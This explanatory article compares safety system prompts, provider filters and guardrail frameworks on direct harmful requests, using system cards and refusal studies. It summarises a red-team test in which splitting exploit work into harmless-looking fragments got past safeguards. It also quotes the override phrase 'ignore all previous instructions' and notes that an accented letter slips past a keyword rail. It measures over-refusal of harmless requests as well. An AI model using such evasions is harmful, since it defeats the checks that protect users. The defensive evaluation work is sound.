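# System-prompt defences and input guardrail frameworks for chat models: how they compare on direct harmful requests

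## Where a refusal can come from

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and carry out requests. A business that offers one to the public usually wants it to refuse harmful requests. The business can write instructions telling the model to refuse, run separate software that checks what users type, and rely on the refusals that the model's maker trained into it. The company that serves the model often runs its own filters as well. These defences look much the same to the user, who gets no help in any of these cases. A developer choosing between them needs to know which one blocked a request, and a test that counts only unanswered requests doesn't show this.

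The simplest case is the direct harmful request, in which a user asks for harmful help without disguise or hidden instructions. Suppose a visitor asks the chat assistant on a bank's website to write a text message that looks as if it comes from the bank and gets customers to hand over their passwords. Several things can happen to that request before an answer reaches the visitor.

### The path of a request

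The bank's own server receives the message first. If the developers have installed a guardrail framework (software around a chat model that checks requests or answers and can stop them), its input check runs here, before the chat model answers. In NeMo Guardrails, a framework from NVIDIA, this check is an input rail. The check may be a simple list of forbidden words, or it may call a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard or Google's ShieldGemma. If the check flags the phishing request, the framework typically returns a fixed sentence and the chat model never receives the request. It is better to call this a block and keep the word "refusal" for text that the chat model itself writes.

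When a request passes the input check, the model receives it along with a system prompt, which the application places before the conversation. The system prompt is text in which the developer tells the model how to behave, including what the assistant is called, which products it may discuss and what tone to take. If it includes instructions to refuse harmful requests, it is called a safety system prompt or a native prompt defence. A system prompt cannot block a request by itself, because it is only more text for the model to process and the model still writes any refusal.

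Unless the bank runs the model on its own machines, the system prompt and the request now go to the provider, the company that serves the model, through an API (application programming interface, the channel by which one program calls another). There the request may meet a provider filter, which runs outside the developer's code. Anthropic describes one such filter, aimed at cyberattacks, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a system card is a company's report on a model's abilities and safety tests). A probe, a small classifier that works on the numbers the network computes while processing text, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate trained language model then classifies the flagged conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether to block. Because the probe depends on the chat model's internal activity, this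 filter runs alongside the model, whereas an input check runs before it. An outside developer could not build the same filter for a model reached only through an API.

If no filter fires, the model writes an answer, which may be a refusal. A trained refusal comes from the model's training, with no added instruction or filter. In the bank's assistant, a single response will not show whether training or the safety system prompt produced the refusal. To find out, the developer has to resend the request without that system prompt and compare the responses.

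The framework may then run an output check on the answer before the visitor sees it, and the provider may filter the answer too. For the phishing request, an output check is needed only if everything earlier has let the request through.

OpenAI divides its defences into refusals from post-training, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption". Offline detection comes too late to stop a single answer, but what a provider learns about an account can affect later answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained Astra so that its refusal boundary can become more conservative and cover more dual-use topics (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) for users flagged as potentially high risk. Two users can therefore send the same prompt and get different trained behaviour. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts from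 one account could plausibly be flagged partway through a run and face the stricter boundary from then on.

### Direct requests, disguised requests and hidden instructions

The bank's visitor asked directly for what he wanted, but someone who expects a refusal may claim to be training the bank's staff, set the message inside a novel, or ask for it in pieces. OpenAI defines such prompts, called jailbreaks, as adversarial prompts designed to get around a model's refusal training and elicit harmful assistance.

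Whether a safeguard blocks a request can depend on how the request is worded, so a high block rate on direct requests is poor evidence about disguised ones. In one of the outside tests that Anthropic commissioned for Fable 5.1, the firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. With the same goal and the same safeguards, the testers got further in ten sessions by splitting the job into fragments that looked like defensive or educational work, which Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those sessions, they ended up with a working exploit after a weaker model had supplied the critical steps.

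Indirect prompt injection is a different problem because the harmful instruction sits in third-party material, such as a web page or an email, that the model processes while working for a user. The user may have asked for something innocent, so a check on the user's request alone can miss the attack.

OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection to mean a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. A demand that the assistant ignore its instructions and print its system prompt would count, though it asks for nothing dangerous. The phishing request would not count, because it is harmful in content but doesn't try to override anything. Some test reports still file plainly worded harmful requests under "direct injection", so the reader has to look at the prompts to see which kind was tested.

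Mixing up the categories can badly distort a comparison. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.99% robustness against direct injection and 99.79% against indirect injection. OpenAI also reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these figures measures how often a model refuses direct harmful requests.

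### How refusal gets into a model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection. A model fresh from this stage continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing. That habit comes from post-training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback as the dominant method. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and their choices train a second model to score answers. Training then repeatedly adjusts the chat model towards answers that score well. If the raters prefer a polite refusal to a finished phishing message, the model becomes more likely to refuse phishing requests. Constitutional AI, a complementary method, takes much of the feedback on harmfulness from an AI model that applies written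 principles.

Newer models, such as OpenAI's reasoning models, are trained to produce a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI says this reasoning helps its models follow specific safety policies and resist attempts to bypass them. The model can then apply the policy to the particular request, whereas an older model might have reacted mainly to the request's wording.

Refusal is a separate layer on top of ability, as can be seen when a company leaves it out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions a "helpful-only" version, made during training and lacking any safeguards, which Anthropic used to measure how well the model could plan and run an online influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, but the helpful-only version could be measured on them, although it fell well short of running a campaign autonomously.

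Later training can weaken the refusals a model learned in post-training. Young cites research in which fine-tuning (further training on a developer's own data) degraded safety mechanisms when that data closely resembled the data used for alignment. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its support transcripts should measure refusals again rather than rely on the rates published by the model's maker.

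### How often current models refuse

Anthropic gives the most usable figures. In its single-turn test, it sends the model one harmful request at a time, across 16 policy areas and seven languages, and reports the harmless response rate, which is the share of prompts where the response did not facilitate the requested harm. It runs the test through the API with no system prompt, and again on claude.ai, its consumer chat site, with a near-final version of the production system prompt. Additional production safeguards, such as real-time probes, are off in both cases. The API column below is therefore close to a measure of training alone.

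| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered |

With no instruction and no filter, these models gave harmful help on roughly three to five requests in a hundred. That probably overstates how often they simply comply, because a partial refusal can count as a failure. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose for a drug and then described in detail how to make injecting safer. Anthropic's deliberately conservative grading flags responses for this kind of procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. Nor is every harmless response a refusal, since safe redirections also count as harmless. The overall rates are averages over 16 policy areas, and the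 results vary considerably between them. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API comes from illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. On child safety the two models were nearly equal, with Fable 5.1 scoring 99.90% and Opus 5 scoring 100%, both without a system prompt.

The newest models are not the strictest. In Anthropic's July card, the older Claude Opus 4.8 scores 97.46% on the API, above every model in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, puts that model slightly below Opus 5, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances. Refusals of harmless requests fell over the same period, from 0.35% for Opus 4.8 to 0.09% for Opus 5 and zero for Fable 5.1, all on the API. The makers may be trading a little strictness for fewer refusals of harmless requests, though differences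 this small could have other causes.

Two features of the tests limit what the claude.ai column can show. First, the API score for Opus 5 mixes runs with thinking (reasoning before answering) on and off, while claude.ai offers the model only with thinking on, so the system prompt is not the only difference between the two tests. Fable 5.1 always runs with thinking on, so its two scores are easier to compare. Second, the test itself changes over time. Anthropic reported 98.51% for Fable 5 on claude.ai in July and 99.54% in September, and attributes the change to routine updates of its evaluations. That shift is as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in the column, so it would be a mistake to rank recent Claude models by these scores.

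OpenAI's Production Benchmarks are a harder test, made up of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use and built around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally. The main metric, the safe completion rate, measures how often the response and any actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies, with system-level safeguards off. GPT-6 Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across the company's safety evaluations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent ordinary traffic. The percentages are also not comparable with Anthropic's, because the prompts and the grading both differ. For direct requests, the scores are less informative than OpenAI's reason for creating the benchmarks, which is that the older standard tests had become "relatively saturated", with recent models scoring so close to the top that the tests could barely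 separate them.

When a model already refuses at rates like these, a defence placed in front of it can add little. If training alone makes the model refuse about 95 in 100 harmful requests, even a perfect input check can change the outcome for only the other five. Young similarly criticises existing benchmarks for often emphasising obvious requests that an aligned model would probably refuse even without a guardrail.

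The figures do not apply to every chat model. A developer who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on private hardware has no provider filter. Refusals can then come only from the model's own training and whatever defences the developer adds, and both need testing in that deployment.

### What a provider filter looks like to the developer

The same model can behave very differently once filters are on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations working in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. In the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score within a fifth of a point of each other in the table above when the extra safeguards are off, which suggests that little of the difference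 comes from training. With the safeguards on, the testing firm Vals AI saw Fable 5 refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, so most of those refusals must have come from the filter.

When a filter blocks a prompt or an answer, the developer may see an error or a response that records the block. In 2025 Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models rejected a filtered prompt with HTTP status code 400, which means a bad request, and the error code "content_filter". If the filter stopped the model partway through an answer, the call counted as a success and "content_filter" appeared as the finish reason, a field that records why the text ended. Anthropic's API also returned a normal response, with the stop reason "refusal". Google's Gemini API could return a block reason and no answer text. These names and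 codes change between versions, so developers should check the current documentation before writing tests that depend on them. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a block on Fable 5 has appeared as an API error with a notice about the usage policy, and one such error can stop a larger job.

The fallback is the form most likely to mislead. Anthropic explains that on most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers them. If a direct request for attack code triggers the filter and Opus 4.8 declines it, the developer sees a polite refusal and may well attribute it to Fable 5.1's training, when it came from Opus 4.8's training after Fable's filter flagged the request.

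Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* recounts that the system flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Opus 4.8 in the middle of the task. The switch was recorded in a separate log event, not in the response, so anyone who saved only the responses would have missed it. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, included the fallback answers and published blended scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

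Many simpler test scripts keep only the text of the reply and pass it to a judge, which is the model, classifier, word list or person that decides whether a response is a refusal or is harmful. An empty reply contains nothing harmful, so the judge may well mark it as a successful defence by the chat model. A script that treats an error as a network fault may drop the request from the count, which changes the total as well as the score. A stop reason that reads "refusal" can also be mistaken for a refusal by the chat model. To tell the sources of refusals apart, a tester needs to store the status code, the stop reason, the name of the model that answered and any side logs. Refusals by safeguards also matter to developers in practice, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists them among the behaviours that prompts and surrounding code should address.

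Filters also change while the model's name stays the same. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The same biology test could give very different results in July and September with no change in the model's training. A block count is hard to interpret without both a date and a note on which filters were running.

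### The main test sets

Researchers mostly draw their direct harmful requests from a few public collections. AdvBench, from 2023, holds 520 short harmful instructions. It was built to test an attack method, but many later studies send the instructions without the attack. HarmBench, from 2024, pairs a list of harmful behaviours with a classifier that detects whether a model's answer carries them out. At its release, HEx-PHI had 330 harmful instructions, divided evenly among eleven categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies.

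Two other sets measure the opposite error, refusing safe prompts. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench has about 80,000 machine-written prompts that look harmful but are acceptable to answer. A defence that blocked every message would get full marks on AdvBench, so scores on harmful prompts need to be read alongside scores on harmless ones.

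Another weakness of public test sets is that their prompts can end up in the defences' training data. Young ran ten guard models on 1,445 prompts and found that the most accurate, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects contamination, but the new prompts were also harder. Many disguised a harmful request as academic research or company business, and only ten were plain dangerous requests, so some of the drop must come from the disguise rather than from unfamiliarity. The size of the contamination effect on direct requests is still unknown.

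## What a safety system prompt changes in a model's refusals

A developer who wants more refusals than training alone produces can ask for them in the system prompt, which takes a few sentences of text and no extra software. A model's refusal rate on harmful requests can then rise because the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or because it refuses more of everything. A test made up only of harmful requests doesn't show which has happened. Most of the research suggests that models refuse more of everything, though there are exceptions among models that refuse little to begin with.

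### What the prompt contains

Microsoft's *Safety system message templates*, meant for developers on its Azure cloud service, show the usual parts of a safety system prompt. The core is a set of prohibitions that begin with "You must not", grouped by category of harm, such as hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. One of them prohibits physically or emotionally harmful content even if the user invents a justification for it. Microsoft also recommends clear rules on how the model should refuse and what it should fall back on. Many developers put tags or headings around the safety rules to separate them from instructions about tone or products, but these markers don't enforce the rules by themselves.

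For the bank's assistant, such a prompt might name fraud as a category of request to refuse, forbid the model from writing messages that pretend to be from the bank, and tell it to offer the fraud desk's number instead. For doubtful cases, a fallback rule could tell the model to ask what the text is for, such as when a customer pastes in a suspicious text message and wants a better-written version.

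The shortest safety prompts are a sentence or two long. At the other extreme, the prompt in *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) covers five areas of risk, from self-harm to weapons, prescribes a four-part reply, and supplies helplines and sample answers for each area.

Software joins the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of text, with markers showing where each part begins, and the model generates its answer from the whole sequence. Post-training usually teaches a model to give the developer's text priority over the user's, so Microsoft advises developers to put safety rules in the highest-priority instruction they send. The rules still work only by influencing the model's answer. Microsoft distinguishes safety prompts from Azure AI Content Safety, its separate filtering service, and elsewhere calls the prompts effective but "still fallible".

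The same wording can therefore work well on one model and poorly on another. *Safety is a given, cost savings are a bonus*, an engineering article from LY Corporation, the company behind the messaging service LINE, warns that developers have to retune the prompt whenever they change models, and that a refusal rarely reveals which rule led to it. It also argues that a rule's position and the length of the prompt affect how well the rule works. That is plausible, but the evidence it cites comes mostly from question answering, classification and formatting tasks, so the size of the effect on refusals is unclear.

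### Early evidence from inside the models

In 2024 researchers still had no clear account of why safety prompts worked. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin et al., 2024) considers two explanations. A safety prompt might help models recognise harmful requests, or models might already recognise them but answer anyway, in which case the prompt would only make refusal more likely.

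To decide between these, Zheng and colleagues had an OpenAI model write 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions built around shared verbs, so the two sets matched closely in form and length. For example, one harmful question was about how to dispose of evidence after a crime, and its harmless counterpart was about how to dispose of recyclable materials. They put the questions to eight open chat models of about seven billion parameters, first with no safety prompt and then with each of three: Meta's official prompt for Llama 2, a two-sentence version of it, and a prompt from the French company Mistral.

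For each question, the researchers recorded the model's top-layer hidden state at the last input token, which is the long list of numbers from which the model computes the first word of its answer. They then used principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data, to reduce each list to two numbers, so that each question could be plotted as a point on a plane.

On these maps, harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. The prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually at least partly towards the region where the model refused more often, and false refusals rose as the harmless questions moved. Llama 2, which had gone through extensive safety training, complied with none of the harmful questions even without a prompt. Meta's prompt could not reduce compliance further, but it raised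 the share of harmless questions that Llama 2 refused at least once in 20 tries from 4% to 21%. Mistral's first instruction-trained model complied at least once with 65% of the harmful questions without a prompt, 55% under the short version of Meta's prompt, and 20% under the full version.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced the written prompt with trained numbers that go straight into the model. The training pushed the model towards refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones. On 100 AdvBench instructions, average compliance fell from 10.3% with Meta's prompt to 1.4%, while refusals of a fresh set of harmless questions fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. An input placed ahead of the request can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once. When the researchers converted the trained numbers back into the nearest words, they got almost exactly the original prompt, which suggests that rewording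 alone would not have found the improvement. Developers who work through an API cannot use this kind of training because it requires access to the model's internals.

The models were small and mostly from 2023, and a two-dimensional map leaves out much of what a hidden state contains. The study is better evidence for how safety prompts can work than for how much effect they have in current models.

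### Discriminability and criterion

Researchers can draw much the same distinction from a model's answers alone, which helps when a model is available only through an API. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well someone detects something from how readily they report it.

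The method needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses. The false alarm rate, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses. From these come discriminability (d') and the criterion (c):

d' = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

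We can describe a model's refusals by placing every request on a scale of apparent harmfulness. We assume that safe and unsafe requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the model refuses everything above a cut-off. Discriminability (d') is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion (c) is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Lowering c makes the model refuse more requests of both kinds. Raising d' while c stays the same makes it refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. This summarises what a model does, but doesn't show that the model contains any such scale.

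Rearranging the formulas gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(FA) = −d'/2 − c. If d' is 2.36 and c is .553, then z(H) is 1.18 − .553 = .627, so the model refuses about 73% of harmful requests. z(FA) is −1.18 − .553 = −1.733, so it refuses about 4% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens when only d' or only c changes.

| Case | d' | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
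| Starting point | 2.36 | .553 | 73% | 4% |
| Lower criterion | 2.36 | .302 | 81% | 7% |
| Higher discriminability | 3.00 | .553 | 83% | 2% |

On harmful requests alone, the last two rows look almost equally good. The first two values of c are averages that Gupta and Tanwisuth found for prompts that favour answering and prompts that favour refusing. The last row is hypothetical. If ten requests in a thousand were harmful, moving from the first row to the second would block less than one more harmful request and about 27 more harmless ones. Ordinary customers would probably have fewer harmless requests refused, because the safe requests in the experiment sounded dangerous.

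### Eight kinds of prompt on 13 models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority. Answer prompts favour direct help, and Refuse prompts favour declining. Clarify prompts have the model ask a question when the user's intent is unclear. Evidence prompts call for an answer only where the available information supports one, and Safe Help prompts call for a harmless alternative. The other three families cover which instructions the model should follow. Hierarchy prompts put the developer's text above the user's, Source Isolation prompts have the model treat quoted or retrieved text as data, and Transform prompts have it classify or translate a harmful text without following it.

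Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. A vague Refuse prompt told the model to be "safety-first". An explicit one named harmful, illegal or abusive actions and told the model not to give any steps that would enable them. The most detailed level added a fallback for doubtful cases. The main text's example of a fallback is to refuse by default, but the Refuse prompts in the appendix are milder. They tell the model to ask a clarifying question when the user's intent is unclear, and they allow safe analysis of harmful material.

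Each model received the same requests under every prompt, so only the system prompt varied. To measure d' and c, ten open-weight models were given 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest (600 unsafe and 250 safe). Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received far fewer. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, sorted the answers into six types. Only outright refusals counted as refusals, so clarifying questions and safe alternatives did not.

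The average criterion (c) was .302 under Refuse prompts and .553 under Answer prompts, and it was lower under Refuse prompts for all 13 models. More detailed instructions also made the models readier to refuse. The criterion fell from .506 with vague prompts to .435 with explicit ones and .363 with explicit ones that included a fallback. Across those levels d' was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, with no statistically significant difference, so the added detail did not reliably improve the models' choice of what to refuse.

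Prompt family accounted for about 8% of the variation in d' that the other factors left unexplained, and 29% in c. Answer prompts had a d' of 2.46, compared with 2.28 for Clarify prompts and 2.25 for Evidence prompts. The scoring may explain part of that gap, because responding to a harmful request with a question doesn't count as refusing it, even if the model gives no harmful help. In a larger set that also included tests of conflicting instructions, Clarify prompts raised the share of responses that were questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and Refuse prompts raised the share that were outright refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%.

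The choice of model mattered much more. The ten open-weight models all received the same 850 requests, and their d' ranged from 0.98 for a DeepSeek-trained version of Llama 70B to 3.02 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. The gap between the Answer and Evidence prompts is about a tenth of that range. A developer who needs better discrimination will probably gain more by changing the model than by rewriting the prompt.

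The evidence for the commercial models is much weaker. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested them on only 28 to 30 XSTest requests. The 28 requests that all 13 models shared included just eight unsafe ones, so the response to a single request can change the hit rate by 12.5 percentage points. The scoring also left out empty responses caused by a provider's filter. The researchers repeated the analysis on the ten open-weight models alone, and again on all 13 models with the 28 shared requests. Prompt family had a larger effect on c than on d' both times, but the main result depends on the open-weight models.

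Another weakness is the small judge model, which was given the answers without the requests. One human rater labelled 105 answers from the commercial models, and the judge's labels matched on 72 of them (68.6%). Most of the disagreement concerned safe help, where the labels matched on only 5 of 27 answers. This affects d' and c less than the overall figure suggests, because both labels counted as non-refusals in 16 of those 22 disagreements, and the judge matched 18 of the 21 refusals that the rater identified. However, the human check did not cover the open-weight models, which supply most of the evidence.

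Gupta and Tanwisuth ran models with no system prompt but left those runs out of their statistical tests, which compare the written prompts with one another. This omission matters more for a developer, because the tests measure the effect of replacing one instruction with another, and adding safety instructions to a model that had none could have a different effect.

### Adding a safety prompt where there was none

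Older data from Zheng and colleagues allow a rough check, with counts for 2,000 answers to harmful questions and 2,000 to harmless ones for each model and prompt. For Vicuna, an early open chat model, Meta's prompt cut compliant answers to harmful questions from 59 to 6 and raised refusals of harmless questions from 5 to 48. The formulas give a d' of about 4.7 both before and after, while c falls from .45 to −.37, so almost all of the change is in the criterion.

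Mistral's first model gives a different result. Its answers to harmful questions fell from 1,047 to 47, while its refusals of harmless questions rose only from 0 to 9, so d' rose from about 3.4 to 4.6. The starting value is uncertain because z of zero is infinite, so the calculation needs a small correction when a model refuses no harmless questions. Even so, the model had plenty of room to improve, since it answered half of the harmful questions without the prompt. This result can fit with the maps, because the model's hidden states may already have separated the two kinds of question, and the prompt may have made its refusals follow that separation more closely.

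Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, a more recent model, behaved more like Vicuna. Barmina and colleagues ran it on XSTest with no system prompt, with one line telling it that it was a helpful assistant, and with their long prompt. Compared with no prompt, the long one raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.0% to 78.5% and of safe requests from 13.2% to 24.0%. c fell from about .44 to −.04, while d' rose only from 1.34 to 1.50. The one-line prompt, which contained no safety instructions, gave a d' of 1.49, so any small gain in discrimination need not have come from the long prompt's safety content.

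The same control is even more informative on plainly worded harmful requests. On 403 of these from SORRY-Bench, a public refusal benchmark, the model complied with 17.1% when it had no system prompt, 13.2% with the one-line prompt and 13.6% with the long one. Without the one-line prompt for comparison, the drop would have looked like an effect of the safety instructions, although a bland sentence reduced compliance just as well. The result covers only one model, and the long prompt was meant mainly to make refusals more supportive, not more frequent. Still, the control is easy to run and worth including when a developer tests a safety prompt.

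Safety prompts also have mixed effects outside ordinary chat. For models that process images, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports limited and inconsistent gains from these prompts, and more refusals of harmless requests. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, safety instructions changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro by less than half a point each, but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's by 5.5 points.

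The strongest results in favour of safety prompts come from a task where the harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split harmful requests into fragments, sometimes scattered through long documents, and asked models to describe the complete procedure. They then added a system prompt telling the models to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering.

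| Model | Safe responses, no safety prompt | Safe responses, with prompt | Harmless requests refused, no safety prompt | Harmless requests refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

For GPT-oss-20b and GPT-5.2, refusals of harmless requests rose along with safety, as expected from a lower criterion. GPT-4.1 improved on both measures, which a lower criterion alone cannot explain, but its false refusals fell by only about five responses out of 300. These percentages also can't be used to calculate d' and c properly, because Fu and colleagues counted a response as safe unless the judge gave it the highest harm score, but counted only complete refusals of harmless requests as false refusals.

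The prompt in this experiment told the models to work out what the fragments added up to and whether it was dangerous, which they often failed to do by themselves. A direct harmful request doesn't require this step. When Fu and colleagues put the whole request into the text in one piece, the three models gave safe responses at least 91% of the time without any safety prompt.

Even a strong model can have room to improve on direct requests. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 scored about five points higher with the claude.ai system prompt than with none. That prompt does much more than set safety rules, so the gain may not all come from them. A score on harmful requests alone also cannot show whether d' rose or c fell.

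## How guardrail frameworks check a request before the model answers

A guardrail framework sends the user's message to one or more checks and acts on their verdicts. A developer can swap one check for another without changing the framework, so a block rate published for "NeMo Guardrails" or "Guardrails AI" mostly measures whichever checks were used in the test.

### One framework, three different results

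Rob Geada of the software company Red Hat shows how much the check matters in a 2026 tutorial, *Developing LLM guardrail configs locally with NeMo Guardrails*. Geada defines a rail as any function that returns yes or no about a piece of text, and runs three of them in NeMo Guardrails with no chat model attached. The simplest blocks a message containing the phrase "ignore all previous instructions", but allows the same message when one letter has an accent. The other two are a list of 35 word patterns and a small classifier trained to detect prompt injection.

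Geada ran 13 prompts through the same framework, changing only the check from word patterns to a classifier. The patterns gave the right result on five prompts and the classifier on 12. The patterns missed four reworded attacks and blocked four innocent questions, including one about turning off a webcam filter. Thirteen prompts are too few to estimate accuracy, and Geada picked several of them to expose the weaknesses of word patterns.

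These checks look for attempts to override instructions, so they may well let through a plain request for a phishing message. Readers may want to confirm that a check looks for harmful content before comparing block rates on direct harmful requests.

Two requests to the bank's assistant, from different visitors, can test the main kinds of check. One is the earlier phishing request, and the other asks how to tell whether a text message from the bank is fake. Both mention the bank, text messages and fraud, so a check has to separate them by what the user wants.

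### The self-check in NeMo Guardrails

A developer sets up NeMo Guardrails with configuration files that name the models and list the rails to run. Short scripts called flows, written in NVIDIA's language Colang, define what each rail does. For the built-in self-check, NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* gives a flow of a few lines that runs the check and, if it does not allow the message, sends a refusal and stops.

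To check a request, the framework inserts the user's message into the developer's prompt and sends it to a language model as a question. An answer of "yes" means the framework should block the message. The question in NVIDIA's short sample prompt is whether the message would make a language model break moderation policies. A longer sample lists ten grounds for blocking, including harmful data, explicit content and requests to impersonate someone.

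Under the longer prompt, the phishing request should get a "yes". The framework then returns its stock sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that", without calling the model for an answer. The question about fake texts should get a "no", and the framework then makes a second call to produce the answer. NVIDIA's *Input Rails* shows the same sequence in an employee assistant built on GPT-4o mini. A blocked message took one model call, and a question about vacation days took two.

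In that trace, the same model checks the request and writes the answer, in separate calls with different instructions. Only the answering call includes what NVIDIA calls the general instructions, which work as the system prompt. The checking call contains only the policy and the user's message, so the model only has to return a verdict.

The longer policy covers much more than harm, ruling out code, garbled text and even a few words of abuse. In NVIDIA's demonstration, the message "you are stupid" gets the stock refusal. A bank that used this policy unchanged would block angry customers as well as fraudsters. NVIDIA tells developers to treat the samples as a starting point. It also warns that the rail's performance depends strongly on how well the model follows the prompt, and recommends a purpose-built safety model if the current one doesn't do so reliably.

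A reasoning model used to check requests may reach its token limit (1,024 by default) before it writes a visible verdict. According to NVIDIA, NeMo then logs a warning and, with the default parser, treats the empty reply as unsafe and blocks the message. In a test made up only of harmful requests, these failures look like correct blocks. If a provider's filter emptied the reply to the checking call, NeMo would presumably block the message too, and the provider's block would be counted as NeMo's.

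### Matching a message to examples

NeMo Guardrails can also compare a message with examples, in a stage that NVIDIA calls dialog rails. The developer writes sample messages for each intent the bot should recognise, such as "ask for a scam text", and a flow for the bot's response. An embedding model turns the samples and the new message into lists of numbers, which are close together for texts with similar meanings, and the framework finds the samples nearest to the message. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NeMo's effectiveness depends closely on this search.

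In the standard flow, the search only selects examples, which the framework puts into a prompt for a language model to classify the intent. A setting called "embeddings only" skips the language model and takes the closest match. According to NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference*, this setting is off by default and has no minimum similarity unless the developer sets one.

The phishing request should match the scam intent if the developer defined one. The question about fake texts is more likely to match it by mistake, because much of its wording resembles the samples for that intent. If the developer has defined no intents, the framework skips this stage and sends the message to the chat model with the general instructions.

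### What runs by default

NVIDIA leaves the lists of input and output rails empty by default in a new configuration file, so nothing screens the phishing request until the developer adds a rail by name. *Default Guardrail Configurations* describes three ready-made configurations that come with NVIDIA's broader NeMo platform. The one called "default" passes requests straight to the model without safety checks. "Self-check" prompts the model named in the request to check the user's message. "Content-safety" sends both the message and the answer to a separate guard model. A test report that mentions only NeMo's default settings could therefore describe a system with no guardrail.

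*Quantifying the Safety Tax* (zihaoliu, March 2026) compared a system prompt with both frameworks. In that test, NeMo's blocks more likely came from a prompted language model than from a comparison with sample conversations. The article credits them to embedding-based rails that compare content with safe conversations, but none of the built-in input rails in NVIDIA's reference works that way. The article also describes self-check prompts with exceptions for educational questions, and three model calls per request, for an input check, an answer and an output check, which fits NVIDIA's self-check rails. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout, so the same model probably did the checking.

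### Validators in Guardrails AI

Guardrails AI, a framework from a company of the same name, checks text with validators. Each validator tests whether the text meets one condition, such as containing no personal data, and passes or fails it. The developer chooses what happens after a failure. The documented options include asking the model again, repairing the text, returning nothing, raising an error, and only recording the failure.

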